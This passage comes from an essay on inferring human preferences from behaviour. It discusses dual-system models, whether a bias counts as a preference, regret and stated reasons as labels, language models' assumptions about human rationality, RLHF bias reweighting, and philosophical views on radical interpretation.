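Here r₁ and r₂ are the two reward functions, a* is the action that maximises r₁, and ψ sets the penalty for self-control. With ψ = 3, the donut is worth −1 and the kale is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the person eats the donut. When the person chooses a snack for tomorrow, both systems discount the rewards, system 1 more heavily. Peysakhovich shows that the person then chooses kale whenever ψ is at most 2 · γ₂/γ₁, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, the limit is 3.3, so the person who eats a donut today will order kale for tomorrow.

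Peysakhovich tested what an observer would infer from watching simulated people of this kind walk around a grid containing a donut and a kale smoothie. A standard method that assumes rationality inferred that they like donuts, because those who started close to the donut ate it. It did so despite having plenty of data and the true discount factors. A method with the correct dual-system model inferred that only system 1 likes donuts. When Peysakhovich fitted a dual-system model that was slightly wrong about whether system 1 anticipates system 2's later decisions, one kind of mismatch still gave the right order of preferences and the other did not.

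The experiment shows that a better model of behaviour can recover two reward functions where a standard model finds only one. Peysakhovich also claims that standard IRL can lead to interventions that reduce a person's overall utility, and that his model can show unambiguously whether an intervention helps. This second claim depends on a condition he gives in brackets, "provided we assume system 2 utility is an individual's true utility". By that standard, kale is better than the donut by 2. If a designer instead counted both systems and gave system 1 the weight ψ = 3 that it has in the person's decisions, the donut would be worth −1 + 3 × 1 = 2 and the kale 1, so the donut would be better by 1.

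Unlike models of hyperbolic discounting, Peysakhovich's model does not require anyone to ask which day's self matters, which he considers an advantage. But the designer has to ask which system matters instead. Infante and colleagues could reasonably object that a system 2 with its own fixed reward function looks much like an inner rational agent. Peysakhovich notes that he does not mean that little people are literally fighting inside someone's head. That answers the objection as a claim about psychology, but the designer still has to justify giving one reward function priority.

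Even a designer who sides with system 2 has to decide whether the effort of self-control counts. If it does, persuading the person to drink the kale while the donut is on the table leaves them at −2, which is worse than letting them eat the donut. Removing the donut before they see it leaves them at 1, because there is nothing to resist. If the effort does not count, the two interventions are equally good.

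### "Bias" names several kinds of object

A model with one reward function and one planner can also fail to represent what people mean by a bias. In *What are biases anyway*, Armstrong argues that the word covers objects of several mathematical types. Some biases change how a person predicts an action's consequences, while others change how the person uses information. Akrasia, or weakness of will, changes the relative weight of short-term and long-term preferences within the reward function. A prejudice has the same type as an ordinary preference, but people call it a bias because they would rather not have it.

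Suppose a manager instinctively favours applicants from his home town and wishes he did not. A bias-learning system that represents biases in the planner could predict his hiring decisions perfectly while recording the favouritism in the reward function it infers for him. An assistant that maximised this reward function would find him more applicants from his home town. This could happen without any fault in the training, because the designer decided what could count as a bias by choosing which part of the model would represent biases.

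Armstrong adds that a recommender system can gradually make someone's views more extreme, and that the whole process may count as a bias because it departs from perfect rationality. The bias here is a change in preferences over time, which a model that gives each person a single fixed reward function cannot represent.

His list also shows why it is hard to define biases first and preferences second. Many accounts define a person's ideal preferences as those that remain after removing biases. If a bias is then whatever leads the person away from those preferences, the definition is circular. The designer can avoid this only by specifying some biases independently, which requires a standard of good reasoning.

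### When a shortcut is the best a person can do

The usual standard is a planner that always finds the best action, however much calculation this takes. People do not have unlimited time or memory, so they would fail by this standard even if they used their minds as well as possible. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, propose judging people by how well they use the mental resources they have. A resource-rational person uses the way of thinking h that maximises

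E[value of the decision that h leads to] − E[cost of using h]

Some well-known biases may not count as errors by this standard. Lieder and Griffiths discuss anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant starting number. Suppose each step of thought halves the distance to the right answer, and a person loses 1 point for each unit of error and 1.5 points for each step. Someone who starts 16 too high reduces their error by 8 with the first step, 4 with the second and 2 with the third. A fourth step would reduce it by only 1, so they should stop with an estimate that is still 2 too high. Someone who starts 16 too low should stop 2 too low. Both estimates are predictably wrong in the direction of the starting point, but neither person could have done better by thinking longer.

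This explanation makes predictions that an experiment could contradict. If the penalty per unit of error rose from 1 to 10, the same person should take six steps and end up 0.25 away from the right answer. If they still ended up 2 away, they would be either using their resources badly or weighing error against effort differently than the researcher assumed.

Anchoring can therefore be a flaw in reasoning or a sensible shortcut, and Armstrong has argued that it can also be seen as a preference. An assistant should treat the flaw and the shortcut much the same. The person who stops 2 too high doesn't want an estimate that is too high, so an assistant that can easily calculate the right answer should give it to them. If the person really enjoys wine more after seeing a high number, the assistant should leave their valuation alone. Evidence that a bias is a good use of limited thought shows that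 the person didn't reason badly, but it doesn't show that they want the result.

Estimates of mental effort can also contain hidden assumptions. A designer who assumes that resisting a cigarette takes enough effort can describe every cigarette as the best use of the smoker's limited self-control. This is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with adjustable effort in place of an adjustable planner. The designer can avoid this problem with separate evidence about effort, for example from varying the time people have to answer. Zhu and colleagues had a clearer case in their maze, because a limit on memory is easier to specify than a limit on willpower.

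### People disagree about what is rational

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that there is a standard of rationality that everyone accepts, which designers might otherwise use to avoid these decisions. They cite psychological studies as evidence that people disagree. In one of them, *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation*, Miller (1984) asked people in the United States and India to explain other people's behaviour. American adults referred more often than Indian adults to the character of the person who acted, and less often to the circumstances. This is only indirect evidence about rationality, since people can explain an action differently and still agree on whether it was sensible. It is more relevant to how people separate the influence of a person's wants on their behaviour from other influences, which an IRL system also has to do.

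The other study, *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* by Slovic and Tversky (1974), bears on rationality directly. It concerns choices such as the Allais paradox, which Infante and colleagues also discuss. In the version they describe, people consider two pairs of gambles:

| Pair | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| First | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
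| Second | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Many people prefer the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. These preferences are inconsistent under expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Let u(x) be the value of x dollars, with u(0) = 0. The first preference implies that u(500,000) > 0.10 · u(2,500,000) + 0.89 · u(500,000), so 0.11 · u(500,000) > 0.10 · u(2,500,000). The second preference implies the opposite inequality.

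The theory does not specify which of the two choices the person should change. Someone could also reject the theory because they think certainty has a value of its own, or that winning nothing would hurt more after giving up a guaranteed fortune. A designer who accepts the theory will put this pattern into the planner as a bias, while one who accepts the person's reasons will put it into the reward function.

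Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against the principle that these choices violate, and many continued to violate it after reading them. The principle may still be right, since people can fail to follow a good argument. But an assistant that corrected these people's choices to fit expected utility theory would be overruling them on a point they had considered and rejected.

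## Can people's own judgements take the place of the designer's?

A designer who does not want to decide which behaviour counts as an error could let other people decide. The system would then learn the label "error" from data too, using what people regret, the reasons they give, what they decide after reconsidering and what they say about one another.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes how people's own judgements might take the place of most of the designer's. The designer labels a few examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, and adds some general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational. In his optimistic scenario, this gives the system a rough idea of what a preference is, so it can interpret psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. These contain far more judgements than any designer could write down.

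In the pessimistic scenario, the examples do not generalise because biases and preferences are mixed together. For instance, the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. A system without a good enough idea of what a preference is would treat a psychology paper as just more behaviour, a record of what somebody typed. Armstrong compares this to hearing a dishonest politician's speech, which is evidence about the politician but not in the way its words suggest. A more intelligent system would have the same problem, because there would still be too few labels to show how to separate biases from preferences.

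A commenter on the post, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone puts off a task and disapproves of doing so, and their wants and beliefs were the same when they acted and when they judged, the difference must come from bias. A record of actions alone doesn't provide this evidence. But someone still has to say whether the bias affected the action, the approval or both. Martin expected designers to need fewer labels with both sources of information, but still some.

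### Regret changes with time

A designer can use regret to distinguish between two people who smoke equally often, one contentedly and one not. Using regret as a label requires the designer to assume that people remember the choice accurately and that their later judgement has more authority than their judgement when they chose.

Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that people regret choosing work over pleasure more as time passes. In one of their results, described in Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009), college students thought they had relaxed too much during a recent winter break but studied and worked too much during the previous year's. According to Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake*, Kivetz and Keinan also questioned alumni about a winter break 40 years earlier. Their explanation is that guilt about indulgence fades, while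 the feeling of having missed out lasts or grows.

A system that learned from such reports could label a student's lazy afternoon an error if it collected them in January, and label the hours of study an error if it collected them a year later. The students were judging two different breaks, so some may have worked harder in the earlier one. Another of the studies avoids this problem by holding the choice fixed. In the manuscript version, Keinan and Kivetz told 124 students about two people, one who chose chocolate cake and one who chose fruit salad, and varied only whether this happened a day, a year or five years ago. The students then judged which person felt more regret, so the study measures guesses about other people's regret.

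Asking people about their choices can also change those choices. Keinan and Kivetz report that thinking about short-term regret led people to choose work and necessities, while thinking about long-term regret led them to choose leisure and luxuries. An assistant that asks "Will you regret this tomorrow?" may therefore push people towards work, while asking about regret ten years from now may push them towards leisure.

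This also complicates the long-run criterion, which relies on a person's view from before the choice. A student may plan in November to work through the break and wish a year later that they had rested. The student holds both views at some distance in time from the break, so a designer who trusts distant views still has to choose between them.

Some regrets probably do not reverse. Keinan and Kivetz expect compulsive buyers with extreme debts and longtime smokers with catastrophic diseases to regret what they did. A designer can check whether a regret lasts by asking people about it at several points in time. If it does, the label does not depend on when the survey was done, but it still depends on the rule that lasting regret marks an error.

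### Reasons and second thoughts

People's reasons can show what they believed when they chose. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) gives the example of a person who doubted that a product's plant-based ingredients would protect them well enough. A low rating alone could mean the person disliked natural products. The stated reason points to a belief, which an assistant could check and correct. In the study, models predicted people's interest in buying more accurately when they used those people's own reasons than when they used no reasons or somebody else's.

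However, people also give reasons for choices they did not make. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, the kind of comparison developers use to train language models. In 200 trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the responses after the choice. Some participants who did not report the swap defended the response they had rejected, and others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice. A designer who treats stated reasons as the causes of choices will sometimes be wrong, and may not be able to tell when from the reasons alone. The participants agreed with the labels in an existing dataset only 56.1% of the time, whereas guessing would give about 50%.

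The way a designer asks could also shape the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether designers can influence people to express preferences that fit a chosen model of human choice. When this works, the data will be easier to interpret using that model, but a good fit will no longer be evidence that the model describes how people would have answered without the influence.

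Asking people to explain a judgement can change it. In interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered when the interviewer asked them why. Another began to treat weekly working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. These participants may have noticed something important, or they may have moved towards a view that was easier to defend aloud. Counting only the revised judgement means assuming the first explanation.

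In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often such judgements change. Participants chose between two hypothetical kidney patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

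For each repeated comparison, the researchers measured instability as how often a person departed from their own most common answer. Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose patient A eight times has an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% and was higher when the comparison involved more trade-offs. People who took longer to answer were also less consistent, so a designer cannot assume that slow answers are settled ones. Rates in the wider population may be higher, because the study included only the 404 people who passed every attention check and kept coming back.

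Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model of each person's priorities in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less. Some people came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out which ones matter, or because they were tired and wanted to finish. An AI system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but both cases could produce the same answers. The researchers therefore ask whether a system should align with the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else.

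### Onlookers assume that people are rational

Other people's judgements seem useful because onlookers have less reason to excuse a mistake, and many of them can judge the same choice. But an onlooker needs a theory of how people choose. Jern and colleagues (2017) investigated that theory in an experiment that *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes and later reuses.

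Participants ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a model that assumed Boltzmann rationality and inferred the chooser's values from the choices.

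If onlookers interpret choices in this way, a designer who learns from them may end up with the same assumption that bias learning was meant to replace. The experiment does not rule out that onlookers sometimes allow for bias, since nothing about the sweets suggested temptation or confusion. In the donut shop experiment, about half of the participants considered more than what the walker ate most often.

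Onlookers can also mistake an unusual preference for an error. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to care less about risk than those others actually do. Someone who takes a guaranteed £30 over an 80% chance of £45 may look mistaken to an onlooker who expects them to maximise their average winnings.

### Would a complete model of the brain settle the matter?

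In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a function that takes the model as input and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

Armstrong's argument for this starts from the same difficulty as the Alice example, which is that the variables in the brain's program have no labels. Suppose researchers have the entire program and find two parts that receive information from the senses and a third that uses both to pick an action. They could label the first part "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, and the program's structure would be the same. They could even decide that the first two parts only pass information along and that the third does everything else. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than the sensible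 labelling because nobody has to specify where beliefs end and preferences begin.

To choose between the labellings, researchers have to say more about what they mean by a preference. They might require that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, which could rule out swapping the two labels. They could add that shouting and a red face indicate anger, or that a certain situation tends to change people's preferences. Armstrong calls these structural assumptions. The brain model does not supply them, but with enough of them, perhaps only something people would recognise as a preference will fit.

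One objection was that preferences might be something observers calculate from many parts of the program, in which case no single variable should be labelled a preference. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting people, but thought the concept might still become a natural one with some work on defining it. The objection strengthens his conclusion, because the observers' calculation is itself a rule for inferring preferences from the brain.

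A second objection was that separating preferences from everything else makes a program simpler, so a system looking for short descriptions might discover preferences without being told to. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends at the start of the second period, a description that separates each team's goal from its skills needs only a small change. Armstrong replied that some other division may be more convenient for a short description, and that people may find the division between preferences and the rest natural only because they already have a theory of other minds. He thought the question deserved empirical study.

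The objection is reasonable for hockey, where everyone agrees on what the teams want, but it helps less with the regretful smoker. Researchers might find one distinct part of the brain that produces the craving and another that produces the regret. Both may change slowly, so Armstrong's example of a structural assumption would not show which one to call the preference.

Armstrong also considers finding the part of the brain that people use to interpret each other and letting the system use it. If this part is as tangled up as the rest of the brain, finding it requires labels too.

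### What language models learned about people

Language models offer another way to draw on this ability, because their training text contains many descriptions of people's motives and mistakes. In April and May 2024, Liu and colleagues tested what several leading models assumed about human choices. One task used 9,831 choices between gambles, with records of what real people had chosen. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the higher average payout. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48.

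The researchers call the option with the higher average payout the rational choice, which doesn't allow for people who reasonably dislike risk. GPT-4o still predicted behaviour poorly, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would do were closer to people's choices than its predictions of what people would do.

GPT-4o matched people much better when it interpreted choices. Its ranking had a correlation with the human ranking of 0.97 in the task with the sweets and 0.87 in a version with electric shocks, where choosing one shock over two is little evidence of liking it. The model had apparently learned how people explain each other's choices more accurately than how people choose. That could make it a good source of human judgements about error, though these would include people's mistaken judgements.

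Newer tests of related abilities have had mixed results. Researchers at HSE University and the University of Lausanne had five models play a game won by whoever picks the number closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If everyone else averages 50, the best pick is about 33, and if everyone else works this out and picks 33, it is about 22. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models picked higher numbers against first-year students than against game theorists, but still tended to overestimate how much people reason.

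Studies suggest that more reasoning does not automatically correct this. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering usually maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Those were the models' own choices, which may differ from their predictions about people. *OmniSimulator* (2026) tested several Qwen3 models' predictions about real users and found that turning on reasoning mode brought little or no consistent improvement. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), however, found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, though often more rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

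Reasons invented by a language model are also a poor substitute for people's own. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* found that they often made predictions worse. For example, a model might list a plant-based product's natural image as an attraction because the advertisement did, when the person had given it as a reason for doubt.

None of these studies repeats the gambling task on the strongest models of late 2026, and the 2024 result may no longer hold for them. *Position* (2026), an August paper that calls for behavioural tests of AI systems, still cites that result as evidence that language models assume people are more rational than they are.

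### Using a language model to mark biased answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used language models to decide which human judgements a system should trust. Their method, published in May, applies to training from human feedback, where people compare two responses and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann formula for two options:

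P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · [r(A) − r(B)]))

Developers normally use one α for every comparison. If three in four people choose the biased response, a reward model with any fixed positive α assigns that response the higher reward, just as an observer who assumes such an α concludes that the smoker likes smoking.

Horter and colleagues instead set a separate α for each comparison (they call it β, but it has nothing to do with present bias). A language model compares the responses and estimates the probability D that the chosen one reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is

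α = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · [θ − D]))

Here θ is the value of D at which α falls to one half, and k sets how sharply α falls. On the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A comparison with a D of 0.2 therefore gets an α of 0.998, while one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002, so the reward model learns almost nothing from it.

The score depends on both the question and the answer a person chose. For example, people read about Linda, an outspoken former student who cared about discrimination, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who answers correctly gives useful information, so their answer should keep its full weight. On the smaller dataset, the benefit disappeared when the researchers scored only the question.

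To test the method, they used multiple-choice questions designed to bring out known biases. They paired the answer that the dataset treated as correct with a biased one, and simulated people who preferred the biased answer more often than not. They then trained a language model on these preferences. Before this training, the model picked the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger dataset. Afterwards, the results were:

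| Biased choices for each unbiased choice | Correct answers with α fixed at 1 | Correct answers with a separate α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method clearly protected the model from biased training data and hardly changed its performance on a separate test of truthfulness. On the smaller dataset, it did much better than a fixed α (49.2% against about 10%), but the test had only 21 questions, too few to show an improvement over the untrained model.

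These results do not show that the language model worked out for itself what counts as an error. The answer key came from the datasets, and the researchers used it to choose k and θ. On the larger dataset, they also labelled 20 examples of each bias and reversed the language model's scores for biases on which they tended to be wrong. The training helped mainly where the scores agreed with the key. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the scores were more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which they were less than 55% accurate.

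The experiment also used no human annotators. Many of the comparisons real people make have no answer key, such as which of two pieces of advice is kinder. Horter and colleagues assume that a true preference lies behind each biased answer, and acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They respond that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for the Linda problem, where probability theory gives the answer, but less well for the sunk cost fallacy, which they also tested. Someone who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket may misunderstand what the money can still buy them, or may hate the feeling of waste.

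### Whose judgements count

Learning the label from people does have advantages. The judgements can come from many people instead of one design team, and others can inspect them. Shah and colleagues' assumption of near-optimality was partly hidden in a training schedule, but with a method like Horter and colleagues', a critic could read the question put to the language model, list the answers it marked as biased and argue about particular cases. A designer who claims that most people see a certain habit as a mistake can also test that claim with a survey.

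The designer still has to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Suppose 80% of former smokers call a daily cigarette an error, but only 40% of current smokers do. In a survey with equal numbers of each, 60% call it an error. In a survey with four current smokers for every former smoker, 48% do. A system that follows the majority would treat the habit as an error in the first survey and a preference in the second, even though each group's opinions are the same in both.

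A language model has weights of this kind too, although nobody chose them by survey. They depend on who wrote the training text, how often others copied it and what developers rewarded afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may overestimate how rational people are partly because books and articles are edited to remove mistakes. People who write little for publication have less influence on what such a model classifies as an error, even when the behaviour is their own.

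Martin thought better voting methods could remove some, but not all, of the assumptions needed to combine different people's preferences. A designer could, for example, let each person veto any claim that their own behaviour is a mistake. This would protect the contented smoker from a disapproving majority, and it would also protect the plans of a naive procrastinator who expects to start tomorrow.

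## Which remaining assumptions can be defended?

No method described so far works without some assumption that behaviour cannot check. Even a survey of what people regard as mistakes needs a rule for whom to ask. But some assumptions are much easier to defend than others, and a designer can compare them by asking four questions:

- Could evidence overturn the assumption?
- Would the conclusion hold under reasonable alternatives?
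- Would the person concerned accept it?
- How bad would it be if the assumption were wrong?

The question about evidence separates factual claims from value judgements, but sometimes the answer isn't known yet. For example, *From Observation to Intervention* proves that choices alone cannot reveal a fixed perceptual bias and leaves open whether they could reveal confirmation bias. The question about alternatives matters because an assumption needs little defence if it never changes what an assistant does.

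The last two questions also rest on normative assumptions. Asking whether a person would accept an assumption presupposes that the person's acceptance counts, and judging harm requires some idea of what is good for the person. A designer can at least judge the harm under each candidate reward function and see whether the answers differ.

| Assumption | Could evidence overturn it? | Does the conclusion hold under alternatives? | Would the person accept it? | How bad if wrong? |
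|---|---|---|---|---|
| People plan the same way in similar tasks | Yes, in tasks where the observer knows the goal | Often for close variations of a task, less often across kinds of task | Probably, for tasks they find alike | Moderate |
| The observer knows the goal in calibration tasks | Partly | Yes for a professional's serve, no for a parent playing a child | They can say so themselves | Severe, because the error spreads to every later inference |
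| Random errors follow a particular formula | Yes, in tasks where the observer knows the goal | Often not | Few people would have a view | Usually mild, occasionally severe |
| The long-run self has priority | No | Only where the plan and the later choice agree | Yes in advance, no at the moment of choice | Mild for one task, severe over a lifetime |
| The person's considered endorsement decides | No, although evidence can show what they endorse | It depends on when and how someone asks | Yes, but the answer is circular | Limited, if they can change their mind |
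| People behave nearly optimally | Not from behaviour alone | Yes for a weak version, no for a strong one | Yes for a weak version | Severe if the strong version is wrong, and severe to do without the weak one |

The assumption that people plan alike in similar tasks is defensible as far as it has been tested. It can be tested on tasks where people's goals are known. Results from the grid study by Ghosal and colleagues partly contradicted it, because participants steered clumsily but compared routes almost perfectly. Tasks therefore have to be similar in how people act as well as in what they are trying to achieve. An assistant that extends the assumption too far may nag someone who had a good reason to wait, but it will not pursue the opposite of everything the person wants.

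If a designer is wrong about a person's goal in a calibration task, the model could learn the wrong biases. For example, it could treat a parent who loses to their child at chess on purpose as a poor player. A designer can defend the assumption that the person was trying to win if the task was scored and the person had something to gain, especially if the person confirms it.

The assumed form of noise is harder to defend. The standard formula is psychologically odd. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would know the exact value of every action and still choose erratically, whereas real people often choose badly because they misjudge the values. Horter and colleagues conclude that a single fixed noise level is inadequate for real human feedback. A designer can still assume a formula, but should try several and keep only the conclusions that hold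 under all of them. If the resulting estimates of β range from 0.56 to 1, as they did for the unbiased person in Heidhues and Strack's example, the system has not learned whether the person is biased.

Evidence can't settle whether the long-run self should have priority, since two people who agree on every fact about a procrastinator can still disagree about it. An assistant that wrongly favors the long-run self over one tax return does little harm, but if it did so in every decision for thirty years, someone could lose a great deal of free time. Favoring the long-run self is therefore a poor default, though a person can reasonably choose it for a particular decision.

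Giving the last word to a person's considered endorsement seems like the obvious way to do that, but it has its own weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and other research showing that people have blind spots about their own biases. An assistant can make this worse. Horter and colleagues warn that confirmation bias may lead people to accept a language model's prescriptions with little questioning. *From Observation to Intervention* keeps the user's own reports from the observer for a related reason, since a model that receives them may reinforce the bias it is looking for.

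The main argument for relying on what the person endorses is that the alternatives are worse. If the person doesn't decide, the designer or a majority of other people has to, and the person can correct their own mistakes more easily than those of others. Someone who endorsed a strict work schedule and finds it miserable can withdraw the endorsement. The defence therefore depends on the person being able to withdraw an endorsement, and on the assistant not having talked them into giving it.

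Near-optimality is harder to assess because the assumption can be strong or weak. The strong version is that most of what people do is what they want, which is false for smokers who regret smoking. The weak version is only that people get what they want somewhat more often than they would by chance. Behaviour cannot support even the weak version, but an assistant that doesn't assume it cannot tell a reward function from its opposite.

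### Why an interpreter has to assume some rationality

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charge of each particle in his body and how he would move in situations that never arise. Lewis asks which principles would let the interpreter work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. He proposes six, two of which concern what Karl wants.

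Under Lewis's principle of charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis means roughly what the interpreter desires, or would have desired in Karl's place. He makes allowances for a different upbringing (Karl may have learned to like raw eel) and for errors that anyone with Karl's evidence would have made. He answers the complaint that this relies on our own opinion of what people ought to want by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

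The other is the rationalization principle. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so the action he takes should be one with the highest expected value given those beliefs and desires.

Neither principle is enough alone. The rationalization principle excludes the minimiser, who always does what he has most reason to avoid. But it allows the degenerate account on which Karl wants exactly what he does at each moment, because each of his actions then has the highest value. Charity excludes that account, since hardly anyone who misses a train wanted to miss it for its own sake. It also excludes the account on which Karl wants nothing.

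Davidson, in *Mental Events*, gives a reason to think these principles are more than prejudices in favour of people like ourselves. He compares wants and beliefs to length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Someone whose measurements broke this rule would suspect the ruler, or doubt that the rods were rigid. If such violations turned up everywhere, there would be no lengths to measure. Similarly, Davidson argues, an interpreter can accuse people of error only against a background of attitudes that mostly make sense. The interpreter therefore has to credit them with a good deal of consistency.

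On this view, the weak assumption of rationality is part of what "want" and "mistake" mean, rather than an ordinary factual claim or a designer's personal value judgement. Suppose the man who picked up a knife and made a sandwich has done so every morning for forty years. Someone who insists that he wanted to stab himself each time, and always failed, is not using "want" in a way others would recognise.

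Lewis goes further in what he calls a credo, at the end of his paper. If anyone proved that all the known principles allow two perfect interpretations of Karl with different desires, he would conclude that nobody had yet found all the principles. A follower of Lewis could likewise take Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as a sign that some principles are still missing. The theorem shows that fitting the behaviour is too weak a constraint, and their results on simplicity suggest that adding Occam's razor does not help enough.

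Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that because people judge each other's irrationality all the time and often agree, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. But Lewis offers no proof of his credo that enough principles exist to settle every case.

He expects some cases to stay unresolved, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He accepts that there may be no interpretation that satisfies all the principles perfectly, and that several compromises may do equally well. Davidson likewise expects many acceptable compromises, with perhaps no objective grounds for choosing between them.

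The person who puts off a task is a similar case. They may want to spend as little effort as possible and fail because of present bias, or they may want the sunny afternoon and get it. Charity towards a person's aims justifies rejecting the minimiser, but it doesn't favour either explanation here, because nearly everyone has both desires to some degree. The rationalization principle, strictly applied, favours the leisure explanation because it involves no mistake. An assistant that relied on this principle would also conclude that the smoker likes smoking.

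Davidson was not alarmed by this kind of openness. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Suppose someone calls emeralds blue. They may mean green by "blue", or they may wrongly believe that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either account and use it consistently.

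That may be fine for conversation, but an assistant that has to buy this person a blue ring must decide which stone to get. The comparison with temperature also fails for the person who delays. Switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes which of two rooms is warmer, but the choice between the two accounts of the delay determines whether starting today would count as better.

### A stance that predicts well may still get preferences wrong

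The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a more practical defence of assuming rationality, which is that it works. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a strategy he calls the intentional stance. To predict what something will do:

1. Treat it as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act on those wants in the light of those beliefs.

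People constantly use this strategy on things as well as on each other. Dennett recalls an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can sometimes be tricked into taking a worse one. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs in the fullest sense.

If successful prediction justifies the intentional stance, then assuming that people have sensible aims looks like a hypothesis that succeeds every day. Dennett's list of basic human desires includes survival, food and the absence of pain, and he thinks harmful desires need a special story to explain them. The minimiser would need such a story for every action. But comfort and entertainment are also on the list, so wanting a free afternoon needs no special story. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and adjusts downwards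 when circumstances require. He sets aside in this essay the difficult part, which is how to adjust for a particular irrational act.

Armstrong objects to using prediction as a guide. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that Dennett's stance is meant for predicting behaviour, whereas a designer needs preferences that an assistant can safely satisfy. A stance can be excellent for prediction but bad for finding such preferences, as the negated planner-reward pair shows. Armstrong adds that a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

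He also offers an explanation for why assuming sensible aims helps people predict each other. Human goals and the human ability to understand others evolved together, so people find the sensible interpretation easy, but it need not be simple for a system built differently. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of thunder, although spelling it out requires describing a whole mind, which is far more complicated than the laws of electromagnetism. On this view, the stance works in everyday life partly because of what the people using it are like, and a designer cannot expect an AI system to arrive at the same interpretation merely by learning to predict.

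A commenter, Veedrac, disagreed that preferences are only an interpretation. He said he really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies it has the facts wrong. Many numerical scales can represent temperature, including some that give hotter things lower numbers, but it is still a fact that one object is hotter than another. Armstrong answered that an outside observer would not find a single set of preferences in us, but it is enough for people to have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can partly define through empathy and reflection.

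Veedrac's argument is strong for agony and happiness, where people have evidence besides behaviour. It does not help much with the delayed task, because the person wants the afternoon free and also wishes the task were done. A designer can act on what the two agree about without deciding whether preferences are objective. Both would reject the minimiser, and neither expects a system to do so from prediction alone.

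### Is moving an assumption progress?

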